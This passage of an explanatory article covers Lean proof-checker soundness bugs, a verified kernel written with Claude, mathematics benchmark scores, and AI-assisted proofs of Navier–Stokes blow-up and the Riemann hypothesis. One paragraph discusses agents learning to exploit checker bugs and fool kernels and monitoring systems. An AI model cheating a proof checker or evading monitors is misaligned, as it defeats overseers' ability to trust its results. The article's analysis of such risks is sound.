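Apart from the Collatz stunt, there is no sign that any of these bugs let a false theorem through. Triggering one took deliberately constructed input unlike ordinary Lean code, so an honest author was very unlikely to do it by accident. The bugs mattered to people who check proofs from sources they can't trust, which now include AIs.

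Besides closing the gaps, the developers made the kernel check the rules it generates, which it previously accepted without checking, and limited the size of the numbers it computes with. Lean also requires a newer version of the library it uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions had faults that could produce wrong results. A public website for Comparator now runs nanoda by default.

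Paulson's point looks weaker after August. By de Moura's account, nanoda caught all of the first batch of further bugs that Selsam reported, and it caught one of the three in the table. But these were deliberate attacks rather than errors in somebody's theorem, and at least one got past both kernels. A second kernel lowers the risk, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

One worry is that models will start to look for such bugs unprompted. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay announcing a bet on the subject, argues that agents trained to get past a weak checker will learn to cheat it, as models have done with other tests. A model that could fool both the kernel and the systems monitoring it could probably fool many people too. But as of December, Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly told to, only publicity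 stunts made to look that way.

### A kernel with a proof of its own

A proof about the kernel can rule out at least one kind of bug, which searching for bugs can't do. Breitner set out to produce such a proof while on leave that summer. Under his close supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel in Lean, called con-leche, and proved it consistent. When the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Lean users used con-leche to check it.

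"Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an element of that type. The model assigns a set to every type, and a proof has to correspond to an element of the set for the statement it proves. The model assigns the empty set to `False`, so there is no element for a proof of `False` to correspond to, and con-leche can't accept one.

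This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, the kind that caused most of the trouble in the summer. It doesn't make checking slower. To check all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and with eight threads it finishes in about 100 seconds. It accepts all of Mathlib, which is good evidence that nothing in Mathlib depended on one of the old bugs.

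Lean's compiler turns con-leche into machine code, which relies on Lean's runtime, the supporting software that manages memory and large numbers. The consistency proof doesn't cover the runtime, and one of the August bugs was there. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a program written in Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A false proof could get past both programs only by exploiting the same fault in two unrelated compilers or runtimes, or a separate fault in each. The Collatz disproof shows that the second possibility isn't absurd, although it should be far harder when both programs follow a verified algorithm.

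The consistency proof is written in Lean, and the official kernel checked it. If that kernel had another soundness bug, the proof could in principle be wrong, but only if it exploited the bug. Other kernels can also recheck the proof. The Arena includes con-leche among its test cases, and kiota, which shares no code with con-leche or the official kernel, accepted it. De Moura expects Carneiro's team to finish verifying lean4lean within a few months. That would help because lean4lean closely follows the official kernel, so its proof would cover much of the same design.

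The proof also has to be kept up to date. Lean's developers are simplifying the rules that every kernel implements, and Breitner is changing con-leche and repairing its proof to match. At each stage, someone has to make sure that con-leche still implements the version of Lean that people use.

The last assumption is that the set theory behind the model is consistent. More programming can't remove the need for an assumption of this kind, because Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. But the assumption is a familiar one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner on translating between set theory and type theory, the kind of logic Lean uses. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with infinitely many inaccessible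 cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist.

Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic and this extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a statement, so a mathematician who trusts that set theory has no extra reason to distrust Lean's logic on that theorem.

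## Benchmarks of mathematical proof and what their scores mean

A checker can determine whether a single proof is valid. To measure how often a system finds valid proofs, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of problems given to many systems under the same rules. In some benchmarks they grade only the final answer, and in others they grade a formal proof or a proof in prose. A few benchmarks consist of open problems, so any solution is new mathematics.

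Scores have risen so fast that several of the tests are nearly used up:

| Test | Problems | Graded work | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43, research level | Final answer | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| miniF2F | 244, mostly school contests | Lean proof | 29.2% (2021) | 99.6% (July 2025) |
| PutnamBench | 672, undergraduate contest | Lean proof | 7% (April 2025) | 99.7% (October 2026) |
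| FATE-X | 100, doctoral exams or above | Lean proof | 34% (Leanstral 1.5) | 90% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| IMO-ProofBench | Olympiad level | Prose proof | – | 91.9% (Aletheia) |
| First Proof | 10 new research problems per round | Prose proof | 6 of 10 (February 2026) | 9 of 10 (October 2026) |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open conjectures | Lean proof or disproof | 0 (GPT-5.5) | 2 (GPT-6 Astra) |

### Final answers: FrontierMath

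The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Models can run Python code while they work. They submit a short program that returns the answer, and they get one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise, regardless of their reasoning.

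When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

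The 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. A month later, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Two of the remaining 43 are public, and Epoch AI scores models on the other 41, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41.

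Errors like these mostly lower models' scores, because a correct solution doesn't match a wrong answer key. Digital Applied (2026) reports that all scores rose after the revision, while the rankings stayed much the same. If, at worst, nobody could have scored on any of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, a perfect solver would have got 62% on the old version, and a score of 5% would have meant solving about 8% of the valid problems. Nearly all of the rise since 2025 therefore came from better models.

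Models may also have seen the problems before. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned from those solutions, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them, solving 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all the problems but only some of the solutions, and the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the comparisons show no sign that the model learned from the solutions, but they couldn't have detected a small effect.

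Models can also guess. A model asked for the sum of the first thousand odd numbers can add up the first few, notice that the totals 1, 4, 9 and 16 are squares, and answer 1,000,000 without proving anything. FrontierMath answers are much harder to guess, but experiments with small cases can still reveal a pattern that the model can't prove. A high score is good evidence that a model can find answers to research-level problems, but weaker evidence that it can prove those answers correct.

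### Formal proofs and the number of attempts

Guessing doesn't help on miniF2F, PutnamBench or FATE-X, because a problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts a proof. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces scores on miniF2F, the best-known of these tests, from 29.2% in September 2021 to 63.5% in August 2024, and then to Seed-Prover's 243 of 244 problems in July 2025. The systems used very different numbers of attempts to reach these scores.

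Researchers report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 32 attempts all fail is 0.98³², or about 52%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48%. For a success rate *p* per attempt:

```
chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

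with p = 2%:
k = 1       2%
k = 8      15%
k = 32     48%
k = 128    92%
```

The model is equally good in the first and last lines. Extra attempts in Lean require only more computing power, but if the proofs were written in prose, someone might have to read 128 of them to find the one that works.

Allowing more attempts per problem can even reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a model that always proves half the problems in a benchmark and never proves the rest would score 50% however often it tries. A model with a 2% chance of proving any problem on each attempt would score about 2% with one attempt and 92% with 128.

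On real benchmarks some problems are much easier for a model than others, so an average success rate is not enough to calculate pass@k. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of the old set of 48 problems. If every problem had had the same one-in-eight chance of being solved, the model would be expected to solve about 11 different problems across the two runs. It solved eight, because four of the six were the same both times.

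A better method is to make *n* attempts at each problem, count the *c* that succeed, and work out how likely a random selection of *k* attempts is to include a success:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 of 64 attempts at a problem succeed, pass@32 for that problem is about 75%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

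Published scores seldom use the same *k*, and some don't have one. In the table that Jiang and colleagues compiled, a system from 2021 scored 29.2% on miniF2F with 8 attempts, and ReProver scored 26.5% with one attempt two years later, so we can't tell from these scores which was better. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 needed 32 searches of 6,400 generated proofs each, over 200,000 in all, to reach 63.5%. Systems that search step by step count passes, states or expansions, which don't convert into whole proofs, and Seed-Prover's near-perfect result has no fixed total of attempts. A fair comparison would give each system the same money or computing time.

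Formal benchmarks also contain misstated problems. Some can't be solved, like the two PutnamBench problems that GPT-5.5 missed. Others have contradictory assumptions, so a model can prove them without doing the intended mathematics. Jiang and colleagues describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks and their variants that raised 4,833 flags. Many were probably harmless, since the audit flagged problems broadly, but it mechanically confirmed 398 faults, including false statements, theorems that hold only because nothing satisfies their assumptions, and unsound axioms. When two models score near the top of a benchmark, a few such faults can outweigh the difference between their scores.

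### Prose proofs: First Proof

Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, scored about 91.9% on the olympiad problems of IMO-ProofBench, according to InfoQ (2026). Research problems are a harder test, but many of the solved ones have solutions online, which a model may have been trained on or can look up.

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, avoided this problem by using ten questions from their own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. For each question, they had a proof of about five pages or less that they had never made public. They posted the questions with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later, on February 13, 2026. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger works, and many weren't important enough to publish alone.

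Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that most of the experts consulted judged that Aletheia had solved six of the ten FirstProof problems. The experts disagreed only about Problem 8, on which they split five to two. Aletheia has no released solution for the other four problems, according to *RMA* (2026).

This first round had no formal grading and no control over how people used their models. OpenAI acknowledged that people had chosen some of its entries as the best of a few attempts, and that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation. Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects in its introduction that such human input broke the project's rules. The Harvard Mathematics Department says the organisers also found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

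*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) shows why checking was so hard, using two of Aletheia's attempted proofs for Problem 7. One is valid, but the other depends on a well-hidden error about multiplicity. Specialists assume that the groups in the problem are linear, though such groups aren't always linear. A grader who doesn't know this convention may report a gap that no specialist would count and miss the real error.

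The organisers ran the systems themselves in the second round, in May and June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt and of three academic systems that call public models many times. Each had 24 hours for ten new problems, with no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the anonymous solutions, with at least two referees for each. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A flaw was minor if the referee would trust another specialist to fix it and would not need to see the correction.

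At least one system earned a passing grade, meaning minor revisions or better, on seven of the ten problems. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the academic systems, reports six passes among the nine problems it analyses, at about $350 a problem. GPT-5.5 Pro alone passed four of those nine for about $12 each.

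A pass didn't always mean a complete answer. Problem 3 involves several coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights adding up to 1. The task is to find the values of *p* for which there is a chance of at least *p* that the heads weigh at least *p* in total. The problem's authors could prove this only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that proving it up to 1/3 may be as hard as a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil proved it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a new family of fractions, but missed the authors' main idea, which was the link to the old conjecture. All three referees asked for minor revisions, which seems sensible, though a different panel could reasonably have wanted more.

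Grading was stricter in the third round, in October, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale for correctness as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. A blank answer scored zero and a wrong one could score less, which discouraged guessing.

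| System | Main models | Correct | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one query per problem | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | – |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10, with 5 left blank | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

First Proof (2026), the foundation that now runs the project, reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, leaving aside citations and exposition. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone but cost about 50 times as much. MerLean, which uses the same model, solved three fewer than the model did with single queries, so building a larger system around a model doesn't always help. With only ten problems, one lucky or unlucky proof changes a score by ten percentage points.

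Panels of thirty specialists are too expensive for everyday testing, so developers would like models to do the grading. *QEDBench* (2026) compares model graders with experts on university-level proofs. It uses two marking schemes, one based on a course's textbook definitions and one on what experts would accept as correct, because the marks a model gives may depend on which scheme it receives. An automated score for prose proofs should therefore be published with its marking scheme.

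### Open problems

A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, and if the problem has a formal statement, Lean can check the proof. AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 Erdős problems from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public library of such statements, and proved nine statements. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, those nine belong to only seven problems, because the library lists parts and variants of some problems separately, and AlphaProof Nexus unambiguously resolved four of them.

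Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had criticised its use as a benchmark because the problems vary enormously in difficulty and many that AI solved were obscure ones that needed only small changes to known methods. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, he selected 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. One is the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which says that for every whole number *n* above 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/*x*, where *x* is a positive whole number.

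Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, which is stated in Lean, and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. The model has no internet access but can search 476,000 older papers. A result counts if it passes Comparator, the Lean tool for checking untrusted proofs. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none.

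Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It resolved three more conjectures, and the total cost passed $220,000:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 |

These results are much more lopsided than the 2% example. The model solved two conjectures on every attempt and three others on some attempts, but all 172 attempts it completed on the rest failed. If each of those 172 attempts had a 2% chance of success, the probability of them all failing would be only about 3%. Repeating the same attempts is therefore an unpromising way to solve most of the remaining conjectures, although larger budgets might work better.

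A model can do good mathematics and still score low here. It may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes formalising it, especially if the argument needs standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. It also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture implies another famous open problem, which mathematicians would value. Once somebody publishes a solution to a conjecture, later models may be trained on it, so testers will have to drop that conjecture and compare models on the rest.

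Other tests of open problems check an object or a formula instead of a proof. HorizonMath has 101 problems and accepts some formulas if they match a known numerical value to many digits. Its developers regard such formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems, each with its own checking program. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.

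### Which tests still separate strong models

miniF2F, PutnamBench and FrontierMath Tier 4 can still expose a weak model, but they have almost no room left at the top. FATE-X has a little. First Proof separates current systems best, with scores from 0 to 9 in October. New problems in every round protect it from leaks but make its scores harder to compare over time, and the third round allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages where the second had allowed 8. *FrontierMath Erdős* has the opposite trouble to the saturated tests. Four of its five models scored zero, so it can't rank them, but it should become more useful as models improve.

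GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 90 out of 100 on FATE-X is the clearest evidence on graduate-level proof, because Lean checked every proof. The problems are all in algebra, though, which Mathlib covers well. First Proof covers many more fields, and the best systems now prove most of its short research lemmas. Its organisers also make the problems harder than average. Before the second round, they tested candidate problems on several strong models, which solved none of the ten they then used.

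The time people need to solve a problem is a poor predictor of whether a machine will solve it. Contributors to the second round recorded estimates of difficulty in advance. Problem 8 was expected to suit an advanced graduate student in the field, but the referees rejected ProofCouncil's answer. Problem 5 had taken a group of specialists four to five weeks, yet one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which had taken the geometer Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work. The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published.

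Two of the three didn't cite that paper, and one followed parts of it line by line. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author would have been flagged for plagiarism. They also noticed that the hardest steps were rushed, as *QED* reports too. Citations have since improved. In October, referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Most of these proofs would pass as correct, but the writing is still weak and many would need to be rewritten. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition.

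These benchmarks all supply the question, so they don't test whether a system can find one worth answering, as a doctoral student also has to do. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal yet for testing whether an AI system can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

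## New theorems proved with AI, and whether the systems are superhuman

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the summer of 2026. AI systems then helped settle two more in under three months, the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. In between, OpenAI released hundreds of smaller results. These results are better evidence than any benchmark of what the systems can do at their best, but how much people steered the work varied greatly from one result to another.

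### A fluid that blows up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f
∇·u = 0
```

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force. The left side of the first line is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The prize question is whether motion that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether the speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity, or blow-up.

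In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen. A smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and grows longer and thinner, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

It is easy to find a force that makes a velocity blow up. We can pick any incompressible motion that blows up, put it into the first equation and solve for the force. But this force normally blows up too, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity have to become enormous and still cancel so precisely that what remains is smooth.

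Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already come close. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains, they build infinitely many layers, each a harmless solution by itself, and combine them into a cascade that has a singularity. By 2023 the method worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the combined force was still rough.

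OpenAI's effort began on September 1, after its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They gave all the open Millennium problems to a new internal model. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up. They also set easier problems. About 100 agents solved one in 50 hours by showing that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof, and used its coding agent Codex to pass the best ideas from group to group. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

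People therefore chose the problem and decided where to use the computing power, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any of them contributing a mathematical idea. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, which is more than the prize, though OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim it. Willison priced the 300 billion output tokens used on all the attempted problems at $15 million, based on the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same rates, which is consistent with Bubeck's figure.

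The Lean proof and the written one differ in some details. Bastounis and colleagues found a written lemma that controls a function using four extra derivatives, where the Lean version needs five, though they don't claim that the written lemma is wrong. In a much smaller test, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

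### Who deserves the credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, had announced a blow-up result for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had worked in a personal capacity, with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI had started its own work because of a rumour about them.

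Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from what he and Alpöge had typed into OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider problem of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work. A formal proof doesn't help settle who deserves credit, because Lean records which theorems a proof uses but not who first thought of the approach.

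Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa said. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the pair the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

Credit was already a contentious issue. OpenAI had released ten AI-generated results in August, and Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported that mathematicians objected to how the company had handled the release.

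Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's on November 20. In their version, the fluid blows up without any outside force. According to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Terence Tao called the written proof readable but incomplete.

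### Seven hundred papers in a day

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The model therefore made progress on roughly 9% of the problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Most of the results came from a single prompt, so people contributed little beyond the list of problems.

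Some results came with Lean proofs, though Buzzard's audit found that these didn't always prove the main theorem. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers within a day. A sign error had broken an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a related construction. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes such as patched proofs and corrected statements. These are only the errors that came to light on the first day, so they don't establish that just three of the 722 papers were bad, which would be a very good record.

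According to the same article, a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect mathematics from AI wrote that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work and that publishing over 700 documents at once was a display of power. The group urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI, and Tao reposted its statement. Part of the complaint would stand even if every paper were correct, because a company can now produce papers much faster than specialists can read them, and the specialists have to work out which ones matter.

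### Faster multiplication and Fourier transforms

On the same day, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for two of the most basic tasks in computing: multiplication and the Fourier transform, which turns a list of *n* numbers into another list that describes its frequencies. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Faster methods apply the Fourier transform to the digits of both numbers, multiply the two resulting lists position by position, and transform the result back. The best previous methods for either task took about n log n steps. David Harvey wrote in a note on OpenAI's algorithm that most experts believed nobody could do better for multiplication. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the new algorithms need very slightly fewer steps.

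On November 24 OpenAI proved that the fewest steps needed to compute the Fourier transform of a list of n numbers is about n√(log n), in the standard model where each step may only add numbers or multiply them by constants. For a list of about a million numbers, log n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the count falls from roughly 20 million steps to 4.5 million. Both figures ignore a constant factor, which could easily be large enough to make the new method slower at any size people use.

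OpenAI also proved that no method in this model can improve on that number of steps by more than a constant factor. Such results are usually much harder than finding a new algorithm, because the proof has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Andreas Maier (2026) writes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result has a Lean proof.

### What the Riemann hypothesis tells us about primes

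Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for large enough *s*. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. The hypothesis states that, apart from some trivial exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2.

These zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to *x* and li(x) for the standard estimate of that number. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then

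```
|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 8π      for x ≥ 2,657
```

For one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count of primes is 78,498, a difference of 130. The formula allows a difference of at most 550. Counting confirms the formula for one million, but the hypothesis implies that the formula holds for every larger number too.

The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is the same claim about related functions called L-functions. The simplest of these, the Dirichlet L-functions, describe primes in regular sequences, such as the primes that end in 7.

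OpenAI's October release had already included a proof of a weaker result, the generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

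In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result while trying. Alpöge was one of the two mathematicians who examined that result. His timeline for the full proof starts on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result about a "Stepanov determinant", and ends on November 16. He released the proof four days later.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the argument at length. The argument derives from a method that Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis in finite number systems. The aim there is to show that an equation has few solutions. Stepanov did this by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. For instance, (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3, so this zero has multiplicity 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros,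 counted with multiplicity, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

A high multiplicity therefore gives a strong bound, and mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so a proof about ordinary primes needed a substitute for differentiation.

Alpöge had a simplified "toy" setting in which two very different ideas could be combined. He chose to pursue that direction and found the corresponding situation for the real problem. The ideas from the toy setting led him and Claude to theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function on one group into one on another. They would chain many lifts together, each imitating some multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain for a sum over the primes up to *X* should have √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge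 expected this line to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and wrote that there were tens of such moments. Near the end, he says, Claude far outpaced him.

An expert directed this collaboration, and the model supplied much of the mathematics. Hardly anyone expected it. A week earlier, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had been 2035.

### How others checked it

The proof consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Its main theorem uses the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib already contained, so people didn't have to argue about what the theorem means. The Lean community blog reports that dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved exactly matches Mathlib's statement.

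Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that every file compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent kernel nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. Other people ran lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, with the same result.

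*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) mentions a further test that needs no knowledge of the zeta function. Volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It states that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln ln *n*. Comparator accepted the proof of this inequality as well.

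On the morning of November 22, Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels were still checking the full exported proof, and Comparator was still running its kernel stages on the main proof. These checks soon mattered much less, because on November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a far shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, and the next day Rubinstein reported that it had passed Comparator with all six available kernels.

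The other theorems prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use the name for much broader families of L-functions, which this proof doesn't cover. Alpöge expects the method to work for at least some of them.

### Why nobody can read it yet

The original code has no comments, and Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, which draws on ideas from across number theory, many of them known only to specialists. A prose version drafted with Claude is so long that nobody is going to read it. Alpöge first said it ran past 250,000 pages, which he thought inappropriate to publish. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that three days later Alpöge said that number was a joke and the true length was about 60,000 pages.

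Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. By November 22 the draft was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements in the language of classical number theory, but doesn't yet prove any of those outright.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians could follow Masullo's argument but had no good reason to trust it yet, whereas they had good reason to trust Alpöge's proof without being able to follow it.

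### Making the proofs shorter

Sernau's version of the proof comes in two editions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The other has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. Neither explains the proof in prose, but both give a number theorist far less to work through than the original.

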